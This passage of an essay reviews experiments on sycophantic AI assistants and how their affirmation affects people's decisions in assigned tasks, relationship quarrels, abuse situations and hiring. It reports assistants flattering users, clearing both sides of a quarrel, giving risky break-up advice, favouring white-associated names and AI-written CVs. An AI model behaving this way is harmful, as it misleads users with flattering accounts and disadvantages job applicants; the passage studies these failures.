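The paper also treats greater certainty as an improvement in subjective decisions, but its own results are evidence against this. The more sycophantic version raised certainty in those decisions 1.5 times as much as the default version did, without changing what people chose on average. In the tasks with a right answer, it raised certainty at least as much as the default version did and seems to have reduced errors less.

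### Whether assistants are becoming more flattering

The findings would soon be out of date if other assistants were much more sycophantic or becoming so. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their prewritten opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default version in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy trended slightly upward among models released since 2024, though this could be due to chance. If the trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction.

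This comparison covers only a model's first reply to a stranger, whereas in the Penn State research, a stored profile of the user made models more agreeable. One result suggests that newer models can flatter more effectively when told to. By default, GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap at least as much as GPT-4o did. Under the extra instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed it by 0.12 SD, but GPT-5.2 did not narrow it at all. A company could therefore make a current model more flattering by adding a single sentence of instructions.

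Users in this experiment gave companies no reason to make an assistant more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points), and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. They cared more about which model they got, and preferred GPT-5.2.

But the experiment included no assistant that was *less* sycophantic than usual, so it can't show whether users would accept one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) did test one, an objective assistant, and participants rated it significantly lower on respect than an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic ones. It averaged 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic. The ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version. Together the two studies suggest that companies' assistants already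 flatter users as much as users like, so a company that reduced the flattery could lose users.

### How far the result carries

The result comes from one experiment, reported in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The experiment was unusually broad, and the researchers fixed the list of tasks in advance, so they can't have picked the decisions that suited their argument. Over an hour of repeated chats, the average effect showed no sign of wearing off between the first decision and the tenth.

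Although the gap narrowed on average, a minority of participants may have become more entrenched. In the default chats, participants who heard a larger share of considerations supporting their original leaning made choices closer to that leaning or beyond it. Some of them probably drew out that support by arguing for their view, so the assistant may not have caused the difference. The participants who became more entrenched, if there were any, may be the kind of people who talk to an assistant to hear that they are right.

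Unlike ordinary users, participants could earn an extra 25 cents if their messages were engaged and on topic, which gave them a reason to respond to objections they might otherwise have ignored. The assistant also had instructions to keep its replies to about two sentences, so each point it raised was harder to skip than it would be deep in a long answer from a consumer app.

Most importantly, the researchers assigned the tasks rather than asking participants to bring decisions of their own. Participants had formed their leanings only a minute or so earlier, usually with no more than a few dollars at stake and sometimes with nothing. Such leanings should be much easier to shift than a belief central to someone's worldview, as some of the conspiracy beliefs were.

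The evidence is weaker for choices that touched on participants' values. In the moral tasks, such as giving money away or revealing an unflattering fact to a customer, the default version narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.07 SD, with a plausible range from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. This estimate doesn't differ significantly from the effect in the other tasks, but it doesn't establish depolarisation either. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved. That may be why experiments on personal conflicts, where people have their own conduct to defend, have found more harm.

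## Dating and relationship conflicts

Nina went to her ex-boyfriend's art opening without telling her partner, Joel. Three days later he saw her in a photo of the evening, and they quarrelled. Each then described the quarrel to an AI assistant and asked who was in the wrong.

Nina wrote that she had gone with two friends and talked to her ex for five minutes. She hadn't told Joel because he had sulked for two days the last time she mentioned her ex. Joel wrote that he had asked about her plans for that evening, that she had said "seeing friends", and that he had learned the rest from a stranger's photo. Both accounts are true, but Nina left out her answer to his question and Joel left out his sulking.

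The most obvious source of error in a quarrel is hearing only one's own side. Another is the tendency to explain a partner's behaviour by character and one's own by circumstances. Nina, for example, thinks she kept quiet because the subject was awkward, while Joel thinks she is secretive. Joel blames his sulking on a dreadful week at work, while Nina blames it on jealousy. These explanations affect what they do next, because the sulking is more likely to recur if it came from jealousy than if it came from a bad week.

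Other biases affect decisions about starting or ending a relationship. People stay partly because of the years they have already spent together, although those years are gone whether they stay or leave. The years are still worth considering as evidence of what the next one would be like. People also interpret ambiguous messages according to their hopes or fears. After a first date, "Had fun! Crazy week ahead, will text you" could be a promise or a polite refusal.

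An assistant could help Nina with a single question, such as what Joel would add to her account. Or it could tell her that she owes nobody a report on her evenings. Many people now ask AI for relationship advice. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had done so.

### Three experiments on feeling in the right

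Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US to find out how an assistant's verdict affects people in a quarrel. In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the narrator of one of four Reddit posts. In one post, the narrator shares the news of a pregnancy at Christmas, and it reaches a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Reddit users had blamed all four narrators and GPT-4o had cleared them, but the participants didn't know the Reddit users' verdicts.

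Each participant read one reply, which either affirmed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with Reddit. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing something about themselves.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat. Cheng and colleagues accepted only people who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples, which excluded about half of those they recruited. One example was a quarrel like Nina and Joel's, about a visit to an ex's art show. The others involved a friend's secret crush, a party without a sibling and a friend going through a break-up. The researchers balanced the four kinds of conflict, so only about 200 of the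 conflicts discussed were with a romantic partner.

The assistant in these chats was GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Both had to be polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

In all three experiments, people who received affirming replies felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship than people who received disapproving ones:

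| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 points (+62%) | −1.45 points (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 points (+43%) | −1.03 points (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 points (+25%) | −0.49 points (−10%) |

In the live chats, the percentages imply that people's sense of being in the right averaged about 4.2 after the assistant disapproved and 5.2 after it affirmed them, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Their willingness to repair the relationship averaged about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after affirmation, so even the people it affirmed leaned slightly towards making amends.

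The messages participants wrote to the other person are the closest these experiments came to measuring behaviour. After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one. But the recipients were fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so they may partly have repeated the verdict they had just read.

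Replies that sounded like a close friend changed people's judgement of the conflict no more than neutral-sounding ones did, so a machine-like tone gave no protection. Labelling a reply as AI-written didn't reduce its influence either, even though participants trusted it less and rated it lower than the same reply with a human label. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and agreeing with people didn't seem to make the adviser look less objective. In the live chats, 7% of participants who had the affirming assistant spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had the disapproving one.

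Participants also rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming adviser more and were more willing to consult it again. In the live experiment, they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. These differences are modest, given that the other adviser told people over eight turns that they had behaved badly.

The effect on repair may be partly due to how rarely the affirming version brought up the other person's point of view. It did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving version raised it much more often. An affirming assistant could talk to Nina at length about her right to see old friends without mentioning how Joel found out.

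### No neutral reply and no group without a chat

The main objection to these experiments is that they compared affirming replies only with disapproving ones, so either kind could have caused the difference. In the live experiment, disapproval explains the whole gap if people would have rated themselves 5.2 without talking to anyone, while affirmation explains it if they would have rated themselves 4.2.

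Another limitation of the live chats is that nobody judged who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either person. The disapproving assistant told everyone they were in the wrong, including people who probably weren't, so some of the extra willingness to apologise may have been a mistake. The imagined conflicts are better in this respect because Reddit's verdict provides at least some standard for judging fault.

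Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. This is plausible, since someone who asks "Was I wrong?" and gets a list of considerations may well conclude that the answer is no. But it doesn't rule out a group without a chat. People in that group could have recalled their conflict and rated themselves, and the researchers would not have needed to write a neutral reply.

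The comparison still bears on a choice people face, because the affirming version endorsed users about as often as ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, and the disapproving version resembles a blunt friend or the Reddit users who blamed the narrators. The results therefore suggest what Nina might lose by consulting an ordinary assistant instead of a severe critic.

### Affirming replies against neutral ones

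Ibrahim and colleagues later compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one in a preregistered study of 1,099 people. They had previously found that people who used an affirming assistant for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives, and they wanted to test whether it had worsened users' opinions of the people they were in conflict with. After a single conversation, people who used the affirming assistant did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no less inclined to take that person's perspective.

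Their method deals with part of the problem that Cheng and colleagues described. To produce a neutral reply, GPT-4o first wrote an answer with no instruction about whose side to take, then removed any remaining validating language when prompted a second time. In another of their experiments, people could evidently tell the neutral assistant from the affirming one, as they felt much less validated by it and rated it 0.73 SD lower on how far it recognised their strengths.

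How much the later study's null result means depends on the size of effect it could detect. The confidence intervals in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming and disapproving replies produced a gap of roughly 0.64 SD in feeling in the right and 0.26 SD in willingness to repair. If the later study's 1,099 participants were split evenly between the two assistants, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 SD. If affirmation caused half of each gap, the study would almost certainly have detected its effect on feeling in the right (0.32 SD) but could easily have missed its effect on willingness to repair (0.13 SD).

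This assumes that affirmation affects blame and perspective-taking as strongly as it affects people's sense of being in the right, and it may not. Nina might decide that neither she nor Joel had done anything terrible, and so become surer that she did nothing wrong without thinking any worse of him. She would then feel no need to apologise, but a researcher who asked only about Joel's share of the blame would find no change.

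So the two studies can both be right. I think disapproval probably caused a good part of the gap in the live experiment, and one affirming chat probably does less damage than you would conclude from the percentages, though the evidence doesn't show how much less. If people take even neutral replies as approval of what they did, both groups in the later study may have felt approved of, and detecting this would require a comparison group that had no chat.

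### Why chats moderated choices on assigned tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking with a default assistant moved people away from their initial leanings, compared with no chat. Cheng and colleagues didn't make that comparison, which explains much of the apparent conflict with their results on quarrels. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared two assistants, the more affirming one left people further apart than the less affirming one, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings.

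Another difference is that the default assistant in the assigned tasks raised objections that were probably new to people, whereas the affirming one in the quarrels hardly ever mentioned the other side. Good objections are also harder to find in a quarrel. An assistant has as much information about stock funds as most people who ask about them, but the best argument against Nina is what she said when Joel asked about her plans, which the assistant can learn only from her.

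The evidence is mixed on the most obvious explanation, which is that people have more reason to defend their own behaviour than a leaning they formed a minute ago. Conlon and Schwardmann's results offer some support, because the narrowing was smaller and uncertain in tasks that involved moral values. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, the difference in effect between affirmation and disapproval was about twice as large for imagined conflicts as for real ones. Personal stakes may therefore make people harder to persuade either way. The comparison is loose, because the imagined conflicts also came with scripted replies and with narrators whom Reddit users had already blamed.

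Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann measured what people chose, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt and what they intended to do. On assigned tasks, a more affirming chat affected people's confidence but not their choices, compared with no chat. If quarrels work the same way, Nina might apologise as often after an affirming chat as after no chat, but be less sure that she should.

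Together, the experiments suggest that people moderate their views when an assistant raises objections they hadn't considered, and that affirmation mostly preserves their original view. Ordinary assistants seem to raise fewer such objections in quarrels than in impersonal choices. To test this properly, researchers would have to assign people with a current quarrel to an ordinary assistant, a neutral assistant or no assistant, then ask both partners some weeks later whether they had made up.

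### Mixed messages, commitment and break-ups

There is much less evidence on dating decisions themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice and users sometimes pushed the assistant to validate them. Nobody seems to have tested whether assistants help people choose better partners or read a date's messages more accurately.

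*Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to everyday questions. The researchers collected 300 relationship worries from social media, on themes such as jealousy, commitment and emotional needs, and rewrote each in eight ways. In half of the versions, the user assumed they were right. For example, a person who still feels jealous despite constant reassurance writes "I don't know if I should stop feeling this way" in one version and "I think these feelings are valid" in another. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered each of the 2,400 messages and then the follow-up "Are you sure?"

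Phrasing the message as a statement, question or command made no systematic difference. Human raters found that, averaged over the eight wordings, GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in 22% of its first replies and 17% of its second ones. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 34% of both. Many of the messages contain little to object to, which may partly explain the low rates. For example, someone who writes that they fear commitment after a painful break-up may be right.

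For misread messages, it matters more whether the assistant accepts the user's premise, such as "my partner has been acting distant". Human raters judged that GPT-5 Mini accepted the premise in 95% of its second replies when the user's wording assumed that the user was right, and in 67% otherwise. But ratings by Claude 3 Haiku, the model that Choi and colleagues chose as their automated rater for this measure, showed the opposite pattern, with 58% when the wording assumed the user was right and 68% otherwise. Because the raters disagree even on the direction, the effect of a user's wording remains unclear. Replies were also limited to 100 tokens, or about 75 words, which left little room to question a premise.

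Some people are reluctant to ask an assistant about ending a relationship. In *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (2024), an interview study, one participant said it would feel weird to ask an AI "do you think I should break up with him?", and another thought people were too complicated for AI to help. By contrast, in Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, Claire says her former boyfriend, John, told ChatGPT only the bad things about their relationship. She recalls reading chats in which he presented her wish for more regular calls as a sign that the relationship was overwhelming him, and she wonders whether the break-up was his own decision.

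John's chats, as Claire describes them, would make an ordinary disagreement about phone calls look like part of a pattern. But Claire's account is one-sided too. John may have been unhappy for months and used the chats to put that into words, in which case the assistant gave him reasons for a decision he had already made. It is unclear from her account whether his unhappiness or the chats came first.

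### When both partners consult an assistant

If Nina and Joel each use an affirming assistant, both may be told that their reaction was understandable. Neither assistant would have to say anything false, because Nina had reason to expect a scene and Joel to feel deceived. Both would come away with better arguments and wait for the other to apologise. The *ELEPHANT* tests suggest this is realistic, since models cleared both sides of the same quarrel in almost half of cases.

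Two disapproving assistants might do better. Each would tell its user that they had behaved badly, both partners would apologise, and the quarrel might soon be over. Both apologies would be warranted, because Nina was evasive and Joel had made honesty unpleasant. But this result depends on both being partly at fault. If Joel had only asked a friendly question, he would be apologising even though Nina had misled him.

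A better assistant would look for the missing facts before taking a side. It could ask Nina whether Joel knew she was going out and what she had told him. When she types "seeing friends", she may see the problem herself. It could ask Joel how he reacted when her ex came up before. These questions make it easier for the partners to talk to each other and don't require the assistant to decide who was right.

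Couples can also share one conversation, which lets each partner correct the other's account. If Nina leaves out what she told Joel, for example, he can add it. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter turned to ChatGPT as a mediator after she accused her new boyfriend of giving in to anxious thoughts. This is a single light-hearted case, and no experiment seems to have compared a shared chat with two private ones.

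Friends often play this part because they may know both people. In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had discussed a personal situation with an affirming assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26 SD) than those who had used a neutral one. They also expected someone they would normally confide in to take more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). Both effects were larger when that person was a friend or relative than a romantic partner. The differences are small, but they would make Nina a little less likely to call the friend who was there when Joel sulked.

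### When the user describes abuse

Suppose a different woman writes that her boyfriend reads her messages, keeps her bank card and pushed her against a wall last month. He says that she provokes him, and she asks whether she should apologise. The assistant should take her side and tell her plainly that the pushing was wrong and that she didn't cause it. Playing devil's advocate by asking her to consider his point of view would strengthen the belief that she is to blame, which keeps her in the relationship.

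Willingness to repair the relationship is a poor measure of success in such a case. Cheng and colleagues excluded clear-cut wrongs such as physical abuse from their live experiment, so their results don't suggest that assistants should disapprove of people like her. She may also have the opposite bias to the one they studied. According to McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, people ask chatbots questions such as "Am I the problem?" because they are ashamed to ask anyone else. Some of these people are at fault, but others have a partner who has blamed them for years.

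The assistant can't verify her account, but the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubting a real victim does nine times as much harm as supporting someone who isn't one. The assistant should then support the user whenever the chance of abuse is above

harm of mistaken support ÷ (harm of mistaken support + harm of mistaken doubt) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

In Nina and Joel's quarrel the two mistakes cost about the same, which would put the threshold at 50%.

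An assistant can support a user who wants to leave her partner without endorsing how she plans to do it. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) examined real conversations about break-ups from two existing datasets and concluded that the advice put people at risk of harm, particularly those leaving violent partners. The analysis was exploratory, so it is better evidence that dangerous advice occurs than of how common it is. A user who says she will confront her boyfriend tonight and end the relationship may need help working out where she will sleep and who will be with her. An assistant that only praised her courage could put her in danger. Ungless and Sastry advise companies to work with experts on partner violence.

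*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a review of the research, found that most specialised chatbots for intimate partner violence help people after the harm has occurred. It recommends also using them for early intervention and to teach people about healthy relationships. A general assistant may be well placed to notice early signs of abuse, because people tell it about conflicts over messages or a bank card while they still think of them as ordinary quarrels.

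The boyfriend can use the same app. He might write that his girlfriend hides things from him, that he checks her phone because he has been hurt before, and that she makes him lose his temper. An assistant that affirms anyone who sounds hurt would comfort him too, and might help him write a message demanding her password. It would do better to respond to what the boyfriend did, as each of them describes it. He has admitted to checking her phone, and the assistant can tell him that this is wrong without hearing her side.

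## Hiring

Suppose the manager who found his candidate insufficiently hungry has a second finalist, a former colleague's son. He rates both of them out of 10 for drive and for patience with difficult clients. She gets 5 for drive and 9 for patience, while the son gets 9 and 5. He then combines the ratings:

overall score = w × drive + (1 − w) × patience

The weight w is the importance the manager gives to drive. The son wins if w is above 50%, and the other candidate wins if it is below. The manager can therefore give the job to either of them without misjudging anyone, by deciding afterwards how much drive the job needs. If he asks an assistant whether drive matters in sales, it can truthfully answer yes.

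### Changing what the job requires

In experiments from 2005, Uhlmann and Cohen found that evaluators shifted their hiring criteria to favour men for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. Evaluators rated applicants' toughness and communication skills the same regardless of sex, but the applicant's sex changed which of these qualities they considered important for the job. Those who shifted the criteria also believed themselves to be more objective. In a 2007 paper, *I think it, therefore it's true*, Uhlmann and Cohen reported that making people feel objective increased discrimination, particularly among those who already endorsed stereotypes.

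The findings about women have not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, combined materials from both papers in a larger experiment. This time male evaluators favoured the women, especially if the researchers had made them feel objective. Only female evaluators discriminated against women, and that result depended on the method of analysis. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* repeated one of the 2007 experiments, using male students in Japan, and found no significant effects.

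In the larger experiment, participants who saw themselves as highly objective still tended to adjust the criteria, but in favour of the women, the reverse of the original pattern. Some may have been trying not to look sexist, since people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to prefer women. So these experiments are poor evidence about which applicants benefit, but somewhat better evidence that people adjust the criteria to suit a preference.

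*Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* reports an experiment in which people led to think of themselves as objective preferred the younger applicant, even when the researchers had introduced a norm of treating applicants fairly. The norm did lead people to describe expertise as more important and age as less important. An assistant that reminds a manager to be fair might likewise improve his explanation without changing whom he hires.

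### What people learn from an interview

The manager's reasons came from an unstructured interview, in which he asked whatever occurred to him. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested whether such interviews help people predict how someone will perform. They had 76 students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's earlier grades and learned that these were the best statistical predictor available. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not interviewed.

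The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and spacing and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.31 with an interview and 0.61 without one. Using the earlier grades alone would have achieved 0.65. The interview seems to have distracted people from those grades.

Some interviewers questioned a student who secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through. From then on, the student answered yes if the first letters of the last two words in each question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of these interviews broke down. The interviewers felt they had learned about as much as those who got honest answers, rating the usefulness of the information at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 (a difference that could be due to chance).

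Dana and colleagues also describe a real panel that offered a woman a job on the spot, partly because she had stayed composed after arriving 25 minutes late. She had been given the wrong time and thought she was early, but nobody on the panel asked a question that would have revealed this. If one of them had typed "very composed under pressure" into an assistant, nothing in that note would have shown that there was no pressure, and the assistant might have explained at length why composure is valuable.

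The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they create false confidence. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and Dana and colleagues found that predictions were about as accurate with an interview (a correlation of 0.28) as without (0.26). After learning that half the recordings contained random answers, the students still judged 19 of the 32 random interviews to be genuine. In a third study, 57% of 169 students expected even a random interview to produce better predictions than no interview. All the participants were students predicting grades, and the first study involved only seven sets of grades, so the exact correlations shouldn't be applied to sales jobs. Managers also seldom have a predictor as good as earlier grades.

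### Asking about a candidate the manager already favours

A manager can ask an assistant for an opinion on a candidate he already likes, have it rank all the applicants, or let it plan or conduct the interviews. Asking for an opinion is the most likely of these to make him consider evidence he has neglected, because the assistant can point to a work sample he skipped or ask whether the other finalist had an equal chance to impress him. The main danger is that the assistant helps him redefine the job to suit his favourite. Assistants rarely objected openly in Cheng and colleagues' tests of personal advice, and they can nearly always find a reason why a candidate's strengths fit the role.

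The manager could check for this by sending the same file twice, in separate chats. Suppose the file shows that the woman has held three jobs in six years, met her sales target in four of those years, and has a reference from a client who praises her patience. He starts one message with "I liked her a lot" and the other with "She left me cold". A sycophantic assistant might begin with the reference and describe the three jobs as broad experience in the first chat, but begin with the two missed targets and describe the jobs as restlessness in the second. Either reply would seem reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

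A consistent adviser would interpret the three jobs the same way both times. Its verdict could still differ a little, because the manager has met her and his reaction is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the file alone suggests a 60% chance that she would do well (odds of 1.5), and that he likes 55% of the people who go on to do well and 45% of those who don't.

after "I liked her a lot": 1.5 × (55 ÷ 45) = 1.83, or 65%

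after "She left me cold": 1.5 × (45 ÷ 55) = 1.23, or 55%

His opening remark would therefore justify a difference of about 10 percentage points. If the assistant strongly recommends her in one chat and advises against her in the other, most of the difference comes from his attitude rather than anything he has learned about her. Even 10 points may be too much, given how little the interviews added in the experiments by Dana and colleagues.

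A good adviser would also ask what she did to leave him cold. If he says she interrupted him twice, the assistant has learned a new fact about her, which should count equally under either opening. If he can't think of anything, his impression deserves less weight.

One pair of replies wouldn't prove much, because an assistant's answers vary even when the message stays the same. The manager would need to send each version several times and compare both the recommendations and how the assistant interprets each fact. An assistant could pass this test and still be wrong, for example if it consistently marked people down for holding three jobs in six years.

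### Letting the assistant rank the applicants

If the assistant ranks the CVs before the manager has met anyone, his first impressions can't influence the ranking. It can also apply the same instructions to the two-hundredth CV as to the first. Dana and colleagues cite a large literature in which statistical formulas nearly always predicted at least as well as human judges. But researchers had checked those formulas against outcomes, and a manager who pastes CVs into a chat usually has no such check on the ranking he gets back.

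The assistant may introduce its own biases. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures such biases in workplace questions, cites research by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models favoured CVs with names associated with white people in 85% of cases. The models never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

A manager who makes the final choice may not correct an AI's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied people who received biased recommendations. According to *BiasLab*, people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. This suggests that the recommendations created a bias in people's choices instead of merely failing to remove one. People seem to have accepted the recommendations much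 as they accepted faulty answers to puzzles, but here the errors all disadvantaged the same group of candidates.

Sometimes the assistant and the manager make the same mistake. Human recruiters are prone to the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. Suppose one applicant has more experience, another has better references, and a third resembles the first but is slightly worse in every respect. The third should make no difference to the choice between the other two, yet recruiters become more likely to pick the first. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) found that language models were also susceptible. Those models are now old, but the problem would remain for any assistant that shares its user's bias. A manager who gets the same answer from it will think he has an independent second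 opinion.

Applicants use assistants too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) presents evidence that models rate CVs more highly when models wrote them. This differs from sycophancy, since the manager may neither know which CVs an assistant wrote nor wish to favour them. It also differs from rewarding good writing. An employer might reasonably value a clear CV, whoever wrote it, but an applicant shouldn't benefit from happening to use the same model as the employer.

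Even a slight preference can matter when few applicants make the shortlist. In a hypothetical case, an assistant's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the top 10% of applicants get an interview. If the assistant adds 3 points to a CV because of its style, that applicant's average chance of an interview rises from 10% to about 16%. The advantage would shrink as more applicants used the same model to write their CVs, since they would be competing with one another. Applicants who wrote their own CVs would then do worse than before with the same qualifications.

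The manager would find this bias hard to notice by reading the shortlisted CVs, because those CVs may look better to him too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* cites Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who found that algorithmic help with writing CVs increased hiring. To detect the bias, he could have the assistant rewrite a few CVs without changing any facts and see whether their ranks improve.

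### Letting the assistant plan or conduct the interview

An AI assistant can write a fixed set of interview questions or ask them itself. This could reduce the confirmation bias that unstructured interviews allow. When an answer doesn't fit an interviewer's impression of an applicant, he can keep asking follow-up questions until he hears something that does, instead of revising the impression. Fixed questions give him less freedom to do this and let him compare applicants' answers directly. Quiet applicants would also get a turn to speak. Reviews of research on interviews have found that structured ones predict job performance somewhat better than unstructured ones.

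If an AI assistant asked every applicant the same interview questions, any flaw in the questions would affect them all. If the assistant assumes that good salespeople talk about themselves easily, it may ask everyone to describe their greatest success, and quiet candidates will do badly.

The manager will probably read a summary of each interview, which could introduce further errors. The UC San Diego researchers found that models sometimes changed the sentiment of product reviews when summarising them. A summary of an interview could similarly turn a hesitant answer into a confident one. The random interviews that Dana and colleagues devised would be a good test of a system that writes these summaries. If its summaries of random and honest answers were equally confident, the manager could learn nothing from how confident a summary sounded.

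*BiasLab* found that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. It advises organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to use AI for interviews.

In all these arrangements, the manager can still rationalise if he makes the final decision. He might read accurate summaries of ten well-structured interviews, see that the colleague's son scored highest on drive, and conclude that drive was what he had been looking for.

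### Fixing the criteria before reading the files

To prevent this, the manager can choose the weights before he opens any files and learns who would benefit from them. Suppose he decides that patience will count for 60% and drive for 40%. The woman then scores 7.4 and the son 6.6. He can still hire the son, but he would have to override his own rule, which is harder to justify to himself or anyone else. On Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, that should limit his rationalisation.

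Some experimental support comes from a different kind of decision. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ebersole in which people evaluated two studies of whether home care or day care was better for children. One study had assigned children at random, while the other had compared similar children statistically. People tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. This tendency disappeared when they had to say which method was better before seeing the results.

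The study is weaker evidence about favouritism. The researchers also looked at people who believed home care was better but used day care or expected to, and so had reason to hope they were wrong. These people's judgements followed their beliefs rather than their hopes. Committing to a method in advance therefore reduced the influence of what people expected to be true, but the study couldn't show whether it would reduce the influence of what they wanted to be true. A manager who believes that quiet people can't sell is more like the participants than one who wants to do a former colleague a favour.

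He can also adjust the ratings, even when the weights are fixed. If he lowers the woman's patience from 9 to 7 because she "seemed a bit distant", her score falls to 6.2 and the son wins instead. To limit this, he could decide in advance what would earn a 9, such as a client's reference that describes a difficult account, and rate every applicant on patience before moving on to drive. He could also have someone who doesn't know which applicant he prefers do the rating.

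An assistant is well suited to helping at this stage because it can turn a job description into criteria, suggest evidence for each one and point out where two overlap. The manager should ask for this before he mentions any applicant. If he writes "we need someone for sales, and I have a very driven candidate in mind", the assistant may put drive at the top of the list, and fixing the criteria in advance will then not limit his rationalisation at all.

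Sometimes a file contains a good reason to depart from the criteria. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because a formula that predicts someone's habits well will fail on the day he breaks his leg. An applicant for the sales job might turn out to have falsified a reference, which the weights didn't cover. Interviewers often value unstructured interviews because they hope to discover facts like this, but the students couldn't recognise random answers, so there is little reason to trust that interviewers would discover them. A manager can allow for exceptions by writing down the new reason and checking whether it applies to the other applicants. He might find that a falsified reference would disqualify anyone, but that "not hungry enough" also describes the last three people he hired.

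## Investing

Researchers can measure mistakes in investing better than mistakes in hiring or in love, because brokers record every trade and an investor can look up what happened to a share he didn't buy. A manager never finds out how a candidate he rejected would have done.

Owen, a radiographer, has $50,000 in savings. Shares in the company that makes his hospital's scanners have doubled in price over the past year, and he wants to put 60% of his savings into them. He asks an AI assistant whether he is missing anything.

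He may be overconfident, meaning surer of his judgement than its accuracy justifies. Overconfident investors tend to trade a lot without earning more, or to make forecasts that are too precise. He may also be chasing a trend, buying a share because it has recently risen. Trend-chasers' purchases cluster after price rises. Or he may favour the company because he knows its scanners. Investors with this familiarity bias hold far more shares in their employer, their suppliers or companies in their own country than a diversified portfolio would contain.

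Once he owns the shares, he could be subject to another bias, the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. For example, an investor might sell three of every ten winners in a year but only one of every ten losers.

Researchers detect these biases by looking for patterns across many trades, or by comparing people's choices with a plan that should do well on average. A single result isn't enough evidence, because a foolish purchase can double in value.

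### An earlier tool that followed a rule

Automated investment advice is older than AI assistants. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a portfolio optimiser that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. The tool used past prices to calculate which mix of shares offered the best trade-off between expected return and risk. The mix could include the client's existing shares and up to 15 others that the brokerage had selected. The client could then make all the trades with one click.

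After using the tool, clients showed a weaker disposition effect and chased trends less, though neither bias disappeared. In the 2018 version of the paper, D'Acunto and colleagues report that clients who had held fewer than five stocks benefited most. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and performed better. Clients who had held more than ten stocks traded more afterwards, but their average performance did not improve.

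Clients might have started using the tool when they were changing their habits anyway. To rule this out, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's advisers phoned clients to promote it, and compared clients who used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The results held, though the comparison is imperfect because the first group leaves out people who answered but weren't interested. Part of the improvement may also have been automatic. There was no reason for the tool's own trades to favour winners, so a client who clicked the button would look less biased without having learned anything.

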